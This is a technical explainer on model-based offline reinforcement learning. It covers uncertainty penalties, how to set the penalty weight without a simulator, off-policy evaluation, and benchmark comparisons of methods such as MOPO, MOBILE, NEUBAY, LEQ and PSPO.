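Park and Lee tested LEQ on eight AntMaze datasets, which give a reward only at the goal. LEQ reached the goal in 59% of trials on average, while policies trained with MOBILE's official code never did. In a separate comparison, LEQ averaged 58%, which fell to 47% with one-step targets. Replacing the lower expectile with MOBILE's penalty, while keeping the multi-step targets, gave 42%.

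MOBILE's result of zero was partly due to its settings. Park and Lee's own version averaged about 2%, and when they cut the weight on imagined data from 0.95 to 0.25, the average rose to 27%. The larger share of recorded data may have helped partly because transitions from a complete episode, unlike those from short rollouts, have no artificial cutoff.

LEQ's success rate was 51% with rollouts of 5 steps, 59% with 10 and 46% with 15. Park and Lee interpret this as a tradeoff in which longer rollouts reduce the effect of errors in the Q-values but increase the effect of errors in the model. The results varied a lot between seeds, so the best length is uncertain.

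### Why longer rollouts reduce the problem

Ni and colleagues take the same idea much further with NEUBAY, whose rollouts last for hundreds of steps. After updates along an $H$-step rollout, the target for its first state amounts to

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j \hat r_{t+j+1} + \gamma^H Q(\hat s_{t+H},\hat a_{t+H}).$$

The sum consists of rewards that the model predicted, plus a last term from the Q-network. The weight on that last term, $\gamma^H$, shrinks as the rollout gets longer. The table shows this weight for $\gamma=0.99$ and its average over all the states in the rollout that receive an update.

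| Rollout length | Weight of the last value at the first state | Average weight over the rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 0.20 |

Lengthening the rollout from one step to ten barely reduces the dependence on the last value. At 500 steps, an error of 100 in that value adds less than 1 to the first state's estimated value. The estimates for states near the end of the rollout still include almost the whole error, but those states make up a much smaller part of the training data.

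This analysis fits NEUBAY's collapse when a stricter uncertainty threshold shortened its rollouts. It also explains why RAVL can work with very short rollouts and NEUBAY can't. RAVL makes the value estimate at the end of a rollout pessimistic, while NEUBAY mostly avoids using that estimate.

### Do the penalties work by accident?

Sims and colleagues conclude that penalties on model uncertainty mainly fix the edge-of-reach problem, by accident. Model uncertainty tends to be higher far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to lie, so penalizing uncertainty also lowers the values of those states. To check this, they compared MOPO's penalty with the variance of RAVL's value estimates and found correlations of 0.49 on Hopper medium-replay, 0.43 on Walker2d medium-expert and 0.27 on HalfCheetah medium.

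Even at the highest of these correlations, one quantity accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other. But a penalty doesn't have to rank states well to stop values from exploding, as long as it is large enough at the states the policy would otherwise seek out. The collapse under the true dynamics is stronger evidence, because it shows that these methods need pessimism even when there are no model errors. NEUBAY's average results are consistent with this, since adding a small penalty changed its D4RL locomotion score only from 80.1 to 80.4. On Hopper medium, though, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8, so penalties can still help with long rollouts.

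The conclusion is well supported for D4RL's locomotion robots with rollouts of one to five steps, and Sims and colleagues limit it to such cases. They say that models of the main offline benchmarks are highly accurate, that model error is a separate problem, and that designers can combine RAVL with a penalty on model uncertainty. They combined the two on V-D4RL, a benchmark that uses camera images, because keeping the penalty gave better results than removing it.

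Longer rollouts can expose serious model errors even on the same robots. Park and Lee found that LEQ often did well on Hopper and Walker2d before its score suddenly dropped to zero during training. They attribute this mainly to models that sometimes predicted the robot would keep walking when it should have fallen. In the medium-sized AntMaze mazes, all the learned models predicted that the robot could pass through certain walls, and the policy planned routes through them. Pessimism about the last value would not correct such a prediction, and neither would a penalty on disagreement, since the models agreed.

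Offline agents in other settings also have inaccurate models. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) reports a pronounced mismatch between imagined and real rollouts, and large errors in the value estimates throughout training. Overestimated values harmed one agent less on a task with a four-legged robot, so they don't always ruin the policy. The comparison does not separate the effects of model errors from those of edge-of-reach states.

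Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Score-based Models for Generating Penalization in Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, cite the edge-of-reach problem as an example of a hidden bottleneck and propose another. They argue that existing penalties are inaccurate at "cliffs", where the density of the data changes sharply, such as at a robot's joint limits. If the information needed for a good policy lies near a cliff, an inaccurate penalty can keep the policy from using it.

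### Telling the two failures apart

Exploding values and model exploitation can both make a policy perform poorly in the real environment, but they need different remedies. A more accurate model may reduce exploitation without fixing the exploding values caused by edge-of-reach states. A designer can tell the two problems apart using quantities available during offline training.

1. Estimate the largest achievable discounted return. If no policy can average more than $r_{\max}$ per step, the limit is $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Walker2d's reference expert earns 4,592 over 1,000 steps, or about 4.6 per step, so its discounted return at $\gamma=0.99$ is about 460. Allow some margin for a better policy, and for the bonus that soft actor-critic adds to its values for random actions.
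2. Plot the mean Q-value on a logarithmic scale throughout training, both on recorded pairs and at the last states of rollouts. Errors that feed on themselves appear as a roughly straight upward line that passes the limit.
3. Compare the rewards in the model with those in the log. A good policy should beat the log's average, so compare with its best stretches too.
4. Count how many rollouts end in a fall or another known failure, and compare this with recorded episodes of similar speed or quality.

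| Mean Q-value | Rewards in the model | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Far above the limit and rising | Similar to good recorded stretches | Overestimated values at the ends of rollouts |
| Level, in line with the model's rewards | Well above anything in the log | Model exploitation |
| Far above what the model's rewards could add up to | Well above anything in the log | Both |
| Below the limit | Similar to good recorded stretches | Neither is obvious, but the model may be missing failures |

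The last row shows why the fall count matters. A model that never predicts falls can produce ordinary rewards and plausible Q-values even when the real robot falls over after 50 steps.

With a simulator, the designer can repeat the experiment using the true dynamics at the same rollout length. If the values still explode, the model isn't the cause. Without a simulator, the designer can retrain with the minimum over several Q-networks and check whether the values return to a plausible range while the model's rewards stay about the same. For methods that use long rollouts and no penalty, Ni and colleagues suggest lowering the discount factor or slowing the learning of the network that encodes the policy's history. Lowering $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.98 reduces the weight of the last value after 100 steps from 0.37 to 0.13, but it also halves how far ahead the policy effectively plans.

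## Setting the penalty weight and judging the policy before deployment

Each method above requires the designer to set the penalty weight $\lambda$, a halting threshold, or the share of recorded data. Most researchers choose this value by running trained policies in the real environment and keeping the setting that scores best. A designer who has only logged data can't do this and must also decide whether the finished policy is good enough to use.

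### Why λ has no standard value

The weight $\lambda$ converts uncertainty into reward, so the right value depends on the units of both. If a designer counts rewards in cents instead of dollars, every reward grows 100-fold and $\lambda$ must grow by the same factor. The right value also depends on the uncertainty formula. In the earlier example of five networks that disagreed outside the data, a penalty of 0.63 requires a different weight for each formula.

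| Estimate | Value at that input | $\lambda$ for a penalty of 0.63 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted deviation | 0.20 | 3.2 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.40 | 1.6 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.63 | 1.0 |
| Largest difference of means | 1.7 | 0.37 |

These weights match only at this one input. Where the standard deviation is twice as large, the variance is four times as large, so no single factor converts a weight tuned for one formula into a weight for the other.

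The right weight also depends on the ensemble size and the rollout length. Short rollouts mostly stay near recorded states, where the penalty is small at any weight. Longer ones reach more states where the model's error spikes, and there the penalty has to outweigh the reward that the model wrongly predicts.

Ni and colleagues make the weight easier to carry from one dataset to another by dividing the uncertainty by its average over the recorded data:

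$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{U(s,a)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[U]}.$$

Suppose the average uncertainty is 0.02 on one dataset and 0.3 on another, and an unfamiliar lean has five times the average on both. Without normalization, $\lambda=1$ subtracts 0.1 on the first dataset and 1.5 on the second. With normalization, $\lambda=0.2$ subtracts 1.0 on both.

Normalizing cancels any constant factor that comes from the formula or the number of networks. It doesn't cancel the scale of the reward, but a designer can normalize rewards too, by dividing them by their average size. It also doesn't remove differences in the shape of the uncertainty distribution. Ni and colleagues found that uncertainty on recorded data usually has a long tail whose shape varies by dataset. Even on the normalized scale, the best weight differed between datasets (see "How much the penalties help on benchmarks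 and in applied work").

### Adjusting λ during training

Lu and colleagues let the algorithm set the weight. The designer picks a target $\Lambda$ for the average penalty, and at each epoch the algorithm takes a step to minimize

$$J(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log\lambda\,\big(\Lambda - \lambda\,u(s,a)\big)\big].$$

The aim is for $\lambda$ times the average uncertainty to equal $\Lambda$. With $\Lambda=1$ and an average uncertainty of 0.25, $\lambda$ should settle at 4. If the average came from the recorded data alone, this would be the same as Ni and colleagues' normalization.

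Anyone who implements the formula should check its sign. With the uncertainties held fixed, minimizing $J$ as printed moves $\lambda$ away from the target. If the average penalty is too large, the step makes it larger. $\lambda$ can converge only if increasing it makes the policy so much more cautious that the average penalty falls. Lu and colleagues report that $\lambda$ usually converged within the first 50 epochs, so either the policy responds this strongly or their code uses the opposite sign.

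They tested the rule with one setting for all twelve D4RL locomotion datasets: 20-step rollouts, ten networks, the ensemble standard deviation and $\Lambda=1$. The average score was 49.0, compared with 34.2 for their own runs of MOPO with settings chosen for each dataset. This is their most useful result for a designer without a simulator, because they did not tune the setting to each dataset. But the preference for long rollouts and the standard deviation came from simulator experiments on HalfCheetah and Hopper, so only Walker2d tested those choices in a new environment.

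A second setting used 10-step rollouts and $\Lambda=0.5$. Taking the better of the two settings on each dataset raised the average to 57.8, but knowing which is better requires the true scores.

### A separate search for each dataset

Lu and colleagues then tuned the settings separately for each dataset with *Bayesian optimization*, which fits a statistical model to the scores of the settings tried so far and uses it to pick the next ones. The search covered six uncertainty estimates, horizons from 1 to 50, ensembles of 1 to 15 networks, and $\lambda$. Each dataset took about 200 hours on one graphics card. The average score rose to 65.2. The table shows seven of the twelve datasets.

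| Dataset (D4RL v0) | Estimate chosen | $\lambda$ | Horizon | Networks | MOPO, their runs | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | variance | 5.92 | 6 | 12 | 46.5 | 45.7 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | largest predicted deviation | 4.56 | 5 | 7 | 67.6 | 104.2 |
| Hopper medium | standard deviation | 37.28 | 42 | 7 | 17.3 | 69.3 |
| Hopper medium-expert | largest predicted deviation | 39.08 | 43 | 12 | 24.9 | 105.8 |
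| Walker2d random | variance | 0.21 | 12 | 10 | 13.6 | 21.7 |
| Walker2d medium | standard deviation | 5.28 | 14 | 8 | −0.1 | 79.7 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | standard deviation | 2.48 | 47 | 13 | 37.6 | 65.8 |

MOPO's original search covered only 1 and 5 for both $\lambda$ and the horizon, so it could not have found the Hopper settings. The horizon alone doesn't determine the weight. The two largest weights go with horizons above 40, as expected if long rollouts need strong penalties, but Walker2d medium-replay has the longest horizon in the table and a weight of only 2.48. The penalty formula also matters. The ensemble variance never scored well on Hopper but brought large gains on HalfCheetah.

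These results should be interpreted with caution. Lu and colleagues give the search range for $\lambda$ as 1 to 100, but three of the twelve chosen values are below 1. The starting point for Walker2d medium, MOPO's published score of 17.8, is unusually low. The scores are also for the v0 datasets, which Lu and colleagues chose because the Hopper data in that version contain lower returns and so make a harder test.

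They don't state which score the search maximized, but it was almost certainly the return in the simulator, because their conclusion leaves assessing agents "without querying the environment" to future work. The 65.2 therefore measures how well the method can do with the right settings, and a designer with only a log can't run the same search.

### Tuning on the true environment

Tuning settings on performance in the true environment is normal in the field, and it continued in 2026. Ni and colleagues say they tuned two settings per dataset this way, using final performance, and reported the best result for each, as their baselines did. In *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Fellows, Wibault and colleagues object that the online trials behind most offline results go undocumented.

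Tuning this way makes a method look better the more settings its designers try. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, propose reporting the expected best score as a function of how many policies a user can test online. If $F(v)$ is the share of trained policies that score at most $v$, the best of $b$ random picks scores at most $v$ with probability $F(v)^b$. Suppose four settings score 10, 20, 30 and 80. The designers would report 80, but a user should expect 35 if they can test only one policy and about 49 if they can test two.

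They applied this to the Hopper results that the benchmark *NeoRL* (2021) had released for every setting tried. The entries are raw returns.

| Method | 1 policy tested | 3 | 8 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 1,794 | 2,179 | – | – |
| Conservative Q-learning | 1,773 | 2,072 | 2,391 | 2,832 |
| MOPO | 11 | 24 | 46 | 78 |

Behaviour cloning had only three settings, so its row stops at three. A conventional table would show conservative Q-learning well ahead of cloning, 2,832 to 2,179, but cloning is the better choice for anyone who can test at most four policies. MOPO failed at every budget on this dataset. On another dataset, it needed about twice as many trials as two rival methods to overtake them.

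Copying published settings doesn't solve the problem, because the released code may not match the paper. Lu and colleagues found that the HALT state doesn't appear in MOReL's code, that the halting penalty seems to differ from the published one, and that the code sets a minimum of four steps per trajectory, which the paper doesn't mention.

### The Clean Slate protocol

Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, turn the online budget into part of the test. They define a method as an algorithm plus a fixed range for each setting, the same for all datasets. Otherwise, they argue, a paper that changes the ranges from task to task is really proposing a different method for each. The protocol then works as follows:

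1. Draw settings at random from the method's range and train a policy with each, 20 in all.
2. Run every policy for many episodes and store the returns.
3. Pick 8 of the 20 policies at random and simulate a user who chooses among them. Each trial reveals the return of a single episode. A standard rule, the upper confidence bound, decides which policy to try next, favouring those that have done well or have had few trials.
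4. After each trial, take the policy that currently looks best and record its true average return.
5. Repeat the simulation 500 times and plot the average against the number of trials.

A policy's return in a single episode can be misleading. Among policies trained on Hopper medium with ReBRAC, a model-free method, Jackson and colleagues found a group they call *distractor policies*, which had lower average returns but higher best-episode returns than the steadier policies. Suppose a steady policy always earns 80, while each of three erratic policies earns 95 in 40% of episodes and 40 in the rest, for an average of 62. After one episode each, there is a 78% chance that an erratic policy looks best. Some of the measured curves did fall at first as the number of trials grew.

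Jackson and colleagues ran ten algorithms on nine D4RL datasets: three from locomotion, three in which a robot hand turns a pen, one from a kitchen and one from each of two kinds of maze. No algorithm did well on all of them. ReBRAC and IQL, both model-free, were best on five and four datasets respectively for at least one budget of trials. The MOPO, MOReL and COMBO papers had reported leading scores on locomotion, but on the other six datasets these algorithms never ranked above sixth or beat behaviour cloning at any budget.

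Learned models may still be useful outside locomotion. Part of the failure comes from poorly chosen settings, because the ranges came from the original papers, which had tested the three methods only on locomotion. Another part comes from how the methods train their policies. When Jackson and colleagues kept MOPO's model and rollouts but trained the policy with ReBRAC, the combination beat the older model-based methods on six of the nine datasets and tied with MOPO on the other three.

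The protocol still gives model-based methods one advantage that a real user may lack. Like earlier implementations, it uses the simulator's code to decide when an episode ends, such as when the robot has fallen. Jackson and colleagues call this unrealistic and discourage it in future work.

### Estimating the return from the log

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates the return of one policy from data that another policy collected. The most common version for neural networks is *fitted Q evaluation* (FQE). It keeps the finished policy fixed, trains a fresh Q-network on the logged data with the usual bootstrapped update, and averages the network's predicted values over start states. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses FQE because it is simple and scales well, while the alternatives require a model of camera images or difficult corrections for continuous actions.

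*Hybrid Value Estimation for Off-policy Evaluation and Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists three ways to measure the quality of such estimates. *Absolute error* is the gap between the estimated and true values. *Rank correlation* compares the order of the policies by estimated value with their order by true value. *Regret@k* is how far the best of the $k$ policies with the highest estimates falls short of the best policy overall. Suppose three policies have true values of 40, 60 and 80, and estimates of 90, 110 and 130. The ranking is perfect and the regret is zero, but each estimate is 50 too high, so we can't use them to judge whether the best policy is good enough to deploy.

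FQE's record looks much like this example. Prudencio and colleagues describe a study in which ranking policies by their FQE values at the start states worked well enough to select settings, at least for algorithms that keep the policy near the data. They also report that FQE did best overall in a benchmark of policy evaluation methods, though none did well. Fellows and colleagues note that FQE substantially overestimates values in several domains. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov compared selection methods and found that picking policies at random was competitive if the user could test only a few.

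FQE has its own settings, and researchers often tune them using the true returns that FQE is supposed to estimate. *HOPE* (2023), which uses FQE as a baseline, ran it with four stopping tolerances and reported the one with the smallest error or the highest rank correlation, both of which require the true returns to compute. *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference* (2021) estimates the spread of FQE's error by resampling the data, which helps to tell whether two policies differ. But resampling adds no new transitions, so it can't show how wrong the estimate is for a policy that leaves the data.

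A designer can test fitted Q evaluation (FQE) on a policy whose return is roughly known, such as a clone of the behaviour policy, which should earn about the average return in the log. If the log averages 60 and FQE estimates 85 for the clone, the estimate is about 25 too high. The clone is the easiest case because it stays near the data, and the error is probably larger for a policy that strays further from it.

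### Estimating the return from the model

Fellows and colleagues use the ensemble itself to predict the return. Their method, SOReL, first checks whether the ensemble's disagreement matches its error. It computes two averages over the data,

$$\mathcal E = \frac{\lVert \text{average prediction} - \text{truth}\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}, \qquad \mathcal V = \frac{\text{variance of the networks' predictions}}{2\sigma^2},$$

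where $\sigma^2$ is the predicted noise, and picks model settings for which the sum is small and the two terms are about equal. In the earlier example where the five networks disagreed, $\mathcal E$ is 6.1 and $\mathcal V$ is 4.5, so the disagreement gives fair warning of the error. Where they agreed on the wrong answer, $\mathcal E$ is 50 and $\mathcal V$ is 0.0025.

SOReL then runs the policy in each network and takes the median return as its prediction. For example, returns of 70, 74, 75, 78 and 20 give a median of 74, and the 20 is a reason to investigate. Fellows and colleagues report an average absolute error less than a quarter of FQE's, in five simulated environments with three seeds each. A companion method, TOReL, uses the same predicted return to choose settings such as $\lambda$ for other algorithms, including MOPO. It uses the return only to rank settings, because Fellows and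 colleagues don't expect the prediction to be accurate for other algorithms' policies. TOReL did about as well as the simulated user in the Clean Slate protocol, without any online trials.

Fellows and colleagues prove that the loss from using the model is small if $\mathcal E + \mathcal V$ is small, but their proof averages over the states that policies visit in the real environment, while the practical check averages over the logged data. An ensemble can therefore pass the check and still be wrong in states the new policy visits. At $\gamma=0.99$, the bound also gives no useful guarantee unless the sum is below about 0.003.

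Choosing $\lambda$ by predicted return also tends to favour weak penalties, because a small $\lambda$ lets the policy exploit the model, which raises the predicted return. Fellows and colleagues reply that a policy that enters poorly covered regions will increase the disagreement between the networks, and that this is visible before deployment. That is true only where the networks actually disagree.

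A second ensemble gives some protection against a policy that exploits model errors. The designer splits the log by trajectory, trains one ensemble on each half, trains the policy in the first ensemble and scores it in the second. The policy has not adapted to the second ensemble's particular errors, so if it earns 90 in the first and 55 in the second, it was exploiting the first. But a policy that earns 90 in both may still be exploiting an error they share, such as failing to predict a fall.

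### Choosing λ without the environment

These tools can narrow the choice of $\lambda$, even if they can't settle it:

1. Normalize the uncertainty and train policies at a few widely spaced weights, such as 0.2, 1 and 5, with at least three seeds each.
2. Discard any weight at which a seed fails the test for exploding values or predicts rewards well above the log's best stretches.
3. Score the remaining policies and a behaviour clone with FQE and in the second ensemble.
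4. Among weights with similar scores, prefer the larger one, because its policies usually depend less on uncertain predictions.
5. Take one or two candidates to a real trial, with the clone as a fallback.

Held-out checks can rule out a model that predicts poorly at the rollout length in use, but they can't show that a policy is good. A policy cloned from the logged behavior provides a baseline for judging how much a candidate could gain. If logged episodes have an average return of 60 and the best candidate's estimated return is 63, an error of a few points would erase the advantage, so the clone is the safer choice. The clone can still fail, because small mistakes can lead it into states that the log doesn't cover.

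Only real trials measure a policy's true return, and a handful of them leave considerable uncertainty. If a walker completes 20 episodes without falling, its true fall rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. After 100 episodes without a fall, that limit drops to 3%. Comparing two policies takes even more data. If returns have a standard deviation of 20, each policy needs about 128 episodes before a difference of 5 points in average return equals two standard errors.

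Trials should start where a failure would do little damage, at low speed or with a safety harness, and extend only as the results allow. A designer who picks the best of several policies in these trials should run it for new episodes before reporting its return, because the winning score is partly due to luck. Success at low speed is weak evidence of success at high speed, where the robot may again leave the region that the log covers.

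### Common symptoms and what to check

| Symptom | Likely causes | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Return high in the model, low in reality | The policy exploits model errors, or the model misses falls and other failures | Compare sums of rewards, without Q-values. Count falls in the model and in the log. Score the policy in a second ensemble. |
| Policy no better than the data | $\lambda$ is too large, the stopping threshold is too strict, or the log contains nothing better to combine | Compare the average penalty with the average reward. Retrain with $\lambda$ a fifth as large. Measure how far the policy's actions differ from the clone's. |
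| Large differences between seeds | Some runs fail completely while others succeed. Jackson and colleagues' MOPO runs on Hopper medium averaged 46.6 with a standard deviation of 51.1. | Plot each seed separately. Look for exploding Q-values in the failed runs. Run more episodes per policy to separate noisy scores from failed training. |
| Collapse after early progress | The policy has reached states with overestimated values, or has moved into a region that the model predicts badly | Apply the test for exploding values from the previous section. Plot the uncertainty of imagined states over training. Compare earlier saved policies with FQE, since choosing among them by true return is also tuning on the environment. |

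## How much the penalties help on benchmarks and in applied work

The most direct way to measure a penalty's effect is to train the same method with and without it. Researchers have done this for MOPO, MOReL and NEUBAY, and the results ranged from the penalty making a failing policy work to it making a working policy fail.

### The same method with and without its penalty

MOPO is built on MBPO, so comparing the two seems to test the penalty. On the twelve D4RL datasets that Yu and colleagues used, MOPO averaged 36.7 and MBPO 23.5. More than half of the total gain came from two datasets, HalfCheetah medium-expert (from 9.7 with MBPO to 63.3 with MOPO) and Walker2d medium-expert (from 7.6 to 44.6). MOPO did worse on one dataset, Hopper medium-expert, scoring 23.7 to MBPO's 56.0.

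Yu and colleagues also ran MOPO without its penalty. The table gives raw returns, with standard deviations across seeds. The last column is for a variant that replaces MOPO's usual penalty, the largest predicted deviation, with one based on ensemble disagreement.

| Task | MBPO | MOPO, no penalty | MOPO | MOPO, disagreement penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 5,598 ± 1,285 | 6,409 ± 429 | 6,406 ± 35 | 6,449 ± 115 |
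| Walker2d medium-replay | 1,022 ± 586 | 1,421 ± 359 | 1,916 ± 611 | 1,924 ± 752 |
| HalfCheetah, jumping | 2,971 ± 1,262 | −981 ± 5,625 | 4,017 ± 144 | 3,577 ± 461 |
| Four-legged robot, running at 30° | 14 ± 65 | 19 ± 49 | 2,531 ± 137 | 2,256 ± 288 |

On HalfCheetah medium-replay, switching off the penalty in MOPO changed the average return by only 3 points, although the comparison with MBPO suggests that the penalty adds about 800. The penalty did make the runs much more consistent, cutting the standard deviation from 429 to 35. On Walker2d, it raised the average by about 500, less than the standard deviation of the penalized runs. These two D4RL results only partly support Yu and colleagues' conclusion that both penalties do significantly better than none.

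The other two tasks support it much better. Their data came from policies trained to run forward, and Yu and colleagues recalculated the rewards to favour jumping in one task and running at an angle in the other. To earn these rewards, a policy has to enter states that the data hardly covers, where the model is most likely to be wrong. Without the penalty, policies failed completely at the running task, and their results on the jumping task varied wildly between seeds.

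The MOReL experiments included a similar comparison on four simulated robots. Training in the unaltered model often produced policies about as good as those from model-free methods of the time. But on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the real return could fall quickly after a few hundred training iterations, while with the HALT state it rose almost steadily. This difference matters more offline than the final scores suggest, because a designer with only a log, and no simulator to test policies in, can't tell when the unpenalized run has reached its peak and should be stopped.

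Ni and colleagues tested the reverse by adding their normalized penalty to NEUBAY, which normally has none. The Adroit and AntMaze results exclude datasets on which NEUBAY scored near zero.

| Benchmark | $\lambda=0$ | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL locomotion (9) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| D4RL Adroit (3) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
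| D4RL AntMaze (4) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

On the D4RL locomotion datasets, penalty weights $\lambda$ up to 0.2 made no measurable difference to NEUBAY's average score. Variation between its six seeds gives that average a standard error of about 1.5 points, so 80.1 and 80.4 are indistinguishable. The drop to 73.1 at $\lambda=1$ is too large to attribute to chance.

The average score was flat, but scores on single datasets changed a lot. With a penalty, the score rose from 54.2 to 105.8 on Hopper medium and from 24.5 to 48.2 on Hopper random. It rose from 20.8 to 35.9 on a small set of human demonstrations in which a robot hand turns a pen. Each of these three datasets needed a different penalty weight. Heavy penalties left results on the medium-expert datasets largely unaffected and significantly worsened results on six of eight low-quality datasets.

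If a designer could pick the best penalty weight for every dataset, the two Hopper gains alone would raise the D4RL average from 80.1 to 86.4, which is higher than any average in the next table. Picking weights this way requires the true scores, so no one should expect to reach 86.4 using logged data alone. But the gains mean that penalties can still be valuable with long rollouts, and that the difficulty is knowing when to use one.

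The sweep is also somewhat biased against the penalty, because Ni and colleagues reused settings they had tuned at $\lambda=0$. This may explain why the smallest weight cut the AntMaze score from 43.2 to 5.0, while a weight 125 times as large gave 12.0. If excess caution were the only problem, the largest weight should have lowered the score the most.

### Where the benchmarks stand

Comparisons between different methods are harder to interpret, because the methods differ in their models, rollouts and policy training as well as their penalties. The table combines scores compiled by Ni and colleagues with scores for MOReL, PMDB and PSPO from *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, whose current version is from October 2026. The numbers in parentheses, given where the papers report them, are standard deviations between training runs, averaged over the datasets.

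| Method | Source of caution | D4RL locomotion (12) | NeoRL locomotion (9) | D4RL Adroit (6) | D4RL AntMaze (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | Penalty on reward | 70.3 | 28.5 | 13.5 | – |
| MOReL | Halting | 64.3 (10.1) | – | – | – |
| MOBILE | Penalty on value target | 80.0 (1.7) | 60.7 (6.6) | 20.8 (7.9) | 0.0 or 28.9 |
| MoMo | Penalty on unfamiliar actions, constrained policy | 80.9 (2.4) | – | 28.1 | – |
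| VIPO | Penalty, with a model trained for consistent values | 83.6 (0.7) | 73.3 (0.4) | – | – |
| PMDB | Sampling of unfavourable models | 79.9 (0.5) | – | – | – |
| COMBO | Lower values for imagined transitions | 66.8 | 49.0 | – | 22.9 |
| LEQ | Pessimistic average of returns | 76.9 (3.9) | 63.6 (6.4) | – | 64.9 (17.0) |
| NEUBAY | No penalty | 80.1 (8.6) | 64.7 (8.5) | 21.1 (7.4) | 28.9 (10.8) |
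| PSPO | Constrained policy, no penalty | 84.0 (1.1) | – | – | – |
| Conservative Q-learning | Model-free | 61.6 (4.2) | 56.1 | – | – |
| EDAC | Model-free | 76.0 | 50.7 | 23.6 (5.2) | – |
| ReBRAC | Model-free | – | – | 35.2 (3.4) | – |
| Behaviour cloning | Model-free | – | – | 21.5 (4.9) | – |

Most of these scores come from each method's own paper, so the training budgets differ. VIPO and MOBILE were trained for 3 million updates, NEUBAY for 2 million and LEQ for 1 million. MOPO's D4RL score is from a later retuning, and its NeoRL score is from the paper that introduced NeoRL. The settings for NEUBAY and its main competitors were also chosen using the true environment.

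Six methods have average scores between 79.9 and 84.0 across twelve D4RL locomotion datasets. They include penalized methods, a method that samples unfavourable models, and two with no uncertainty penalty. Averages this close give a designer little reason to prefer one mechanism over another. The twelve datasets also leave out pure expert data, on which some model-based methods fail badly. On Walker2d expert, *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* lists RAMBO at 1.6 and MOReL at 62.6, while conservative Q-learning, which uses no model, scored 109.3.

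The methods' scores differ more on the other benchmarks. On NeoRL, where the data is less varied, VIPO leads by a wider margin. MOPO scored 1.0 on NeoRL's medium Hopper data, and EDAC scored 44.9.

On Adroit, a model-free method has the best average score. The pen demonstrations explain part of the gap. They are good, with an average normalized score of 88.7, but they contain only 5,000 to 10,000 transitions for a task with a 45-dimensional state and a 24-dimensional action. Behaviour cloning scored 71.0 on these data and ReBRAC 103.2, compared with 10.7 for MOPO, 30.1 for MOBILE and 20.8 for NEUBAY. A penalty can discourage a policy from relying on a poor model, but it doesn't identify good actions. MoMo also constrains the policy directly, which may be why it scored 74.9, much higher than MOPO, MOBILE and NEUBAY.

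The table has no model-free scores for AntMaze. The model-based methods are given the rule for when an episode ends, which reveals where the reward is because a maze episode ends at the goal. Ni and colleagues therefore compared only methods that had this information. MOBILE's two entries come from two tunings of the same method.

The standard deviations matter to anyone who plans to use a single trained policy. On Walker2d medium, NEUBAY averaged 106.4 with a standard deviation of 23.0, while the best previous method averaged 95.5 with a standard deviation of 0.4. If NEUBAY's scores are normally distributed, about one run in three would score below 95.5. Leaving out the penalty doesn't necessarily cause this spread. PSPO also has no penalty, but its standard deviation is about 1. MOReL's is about 10, even though it uses a pessimistic MDP.

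Of the two penalty-free methods, PSPO scored higher on D4RL, averaging 91.2 across 18 datasets, including expert and full-replay data, compared with 88.2 for PMDB (p-value of about 0.03 in a paired test). PSPO's real returns kept improving even though its predicted returns stayed above them throughout training, so its model is not a pessimistic MDP. The constraint that keeps its policy near a reference policy seems to partly replace the penalty used in other methods. Removing the constraint lowered the score by 6% on HalfCheetah medium, 68% on Hopper random and 79% on Walker2d expert.

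PSPO also does not always use its whole ensemble of ten models. On HalfCheetah, it weighted the models so unequally that training effectively used only one or two, while on Hopper medium-expert it used about seven. So on some robots, training exposes the policy to little of the disagreement that the ensemble is meant to represent.

### Trying what the log leaves out

A penalty treats uncertainty as a reason to stay away. The Bayesian alternative treats it as something the policy can resolve once it is running. The two approaches maximize different quantities. Writing $J(\pi,m)$ for the return of policy $\pi$ in model $m$, the cautious and the Bayesian objectives are

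$$\max_\pi\, \min_{m}\, J(\pi,m) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}_{m}\big[J(\pi,m)\big].$$

A robust MDP maximizes return under the worst plausible model, and a reward penalty is a softer form of this objective. Another approach maximizes average return over the plausible models. A policy with memory, like NEUBAY's, can also adapt during an episode.

Ni and colleagues illustrate this with a *two-armed bandit*, a problem with two levers and no changing state. Each pull gives a reward of 1 or 0. The log contains 1,000 pulls of one lever, in ten episodes of 100, and none of the other. The recorded lever gives a reward of 1 half the time. After training on these data, the reward models in an ensemble make similar predictions for the recorded lever and very different ones for the other, where the uncertainty is about ten times as high.

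Suppose the uncertainty is 0.02 for the recorded lever and 0.2 for the unrecorded one. Even in a model where the unrecorded lever gives a reward of 1 every time, its penalized reward is $1-0.2\lambda$, compared with $0.5-0.02\lambda$ for the recorded lever. When $\lambda$ is above $0.5/0.18 \approx 2.8$, the recorded lever has the higher penalized reward in every model, so the agent never pulls the unrecorded lever or learns what reward it gives.

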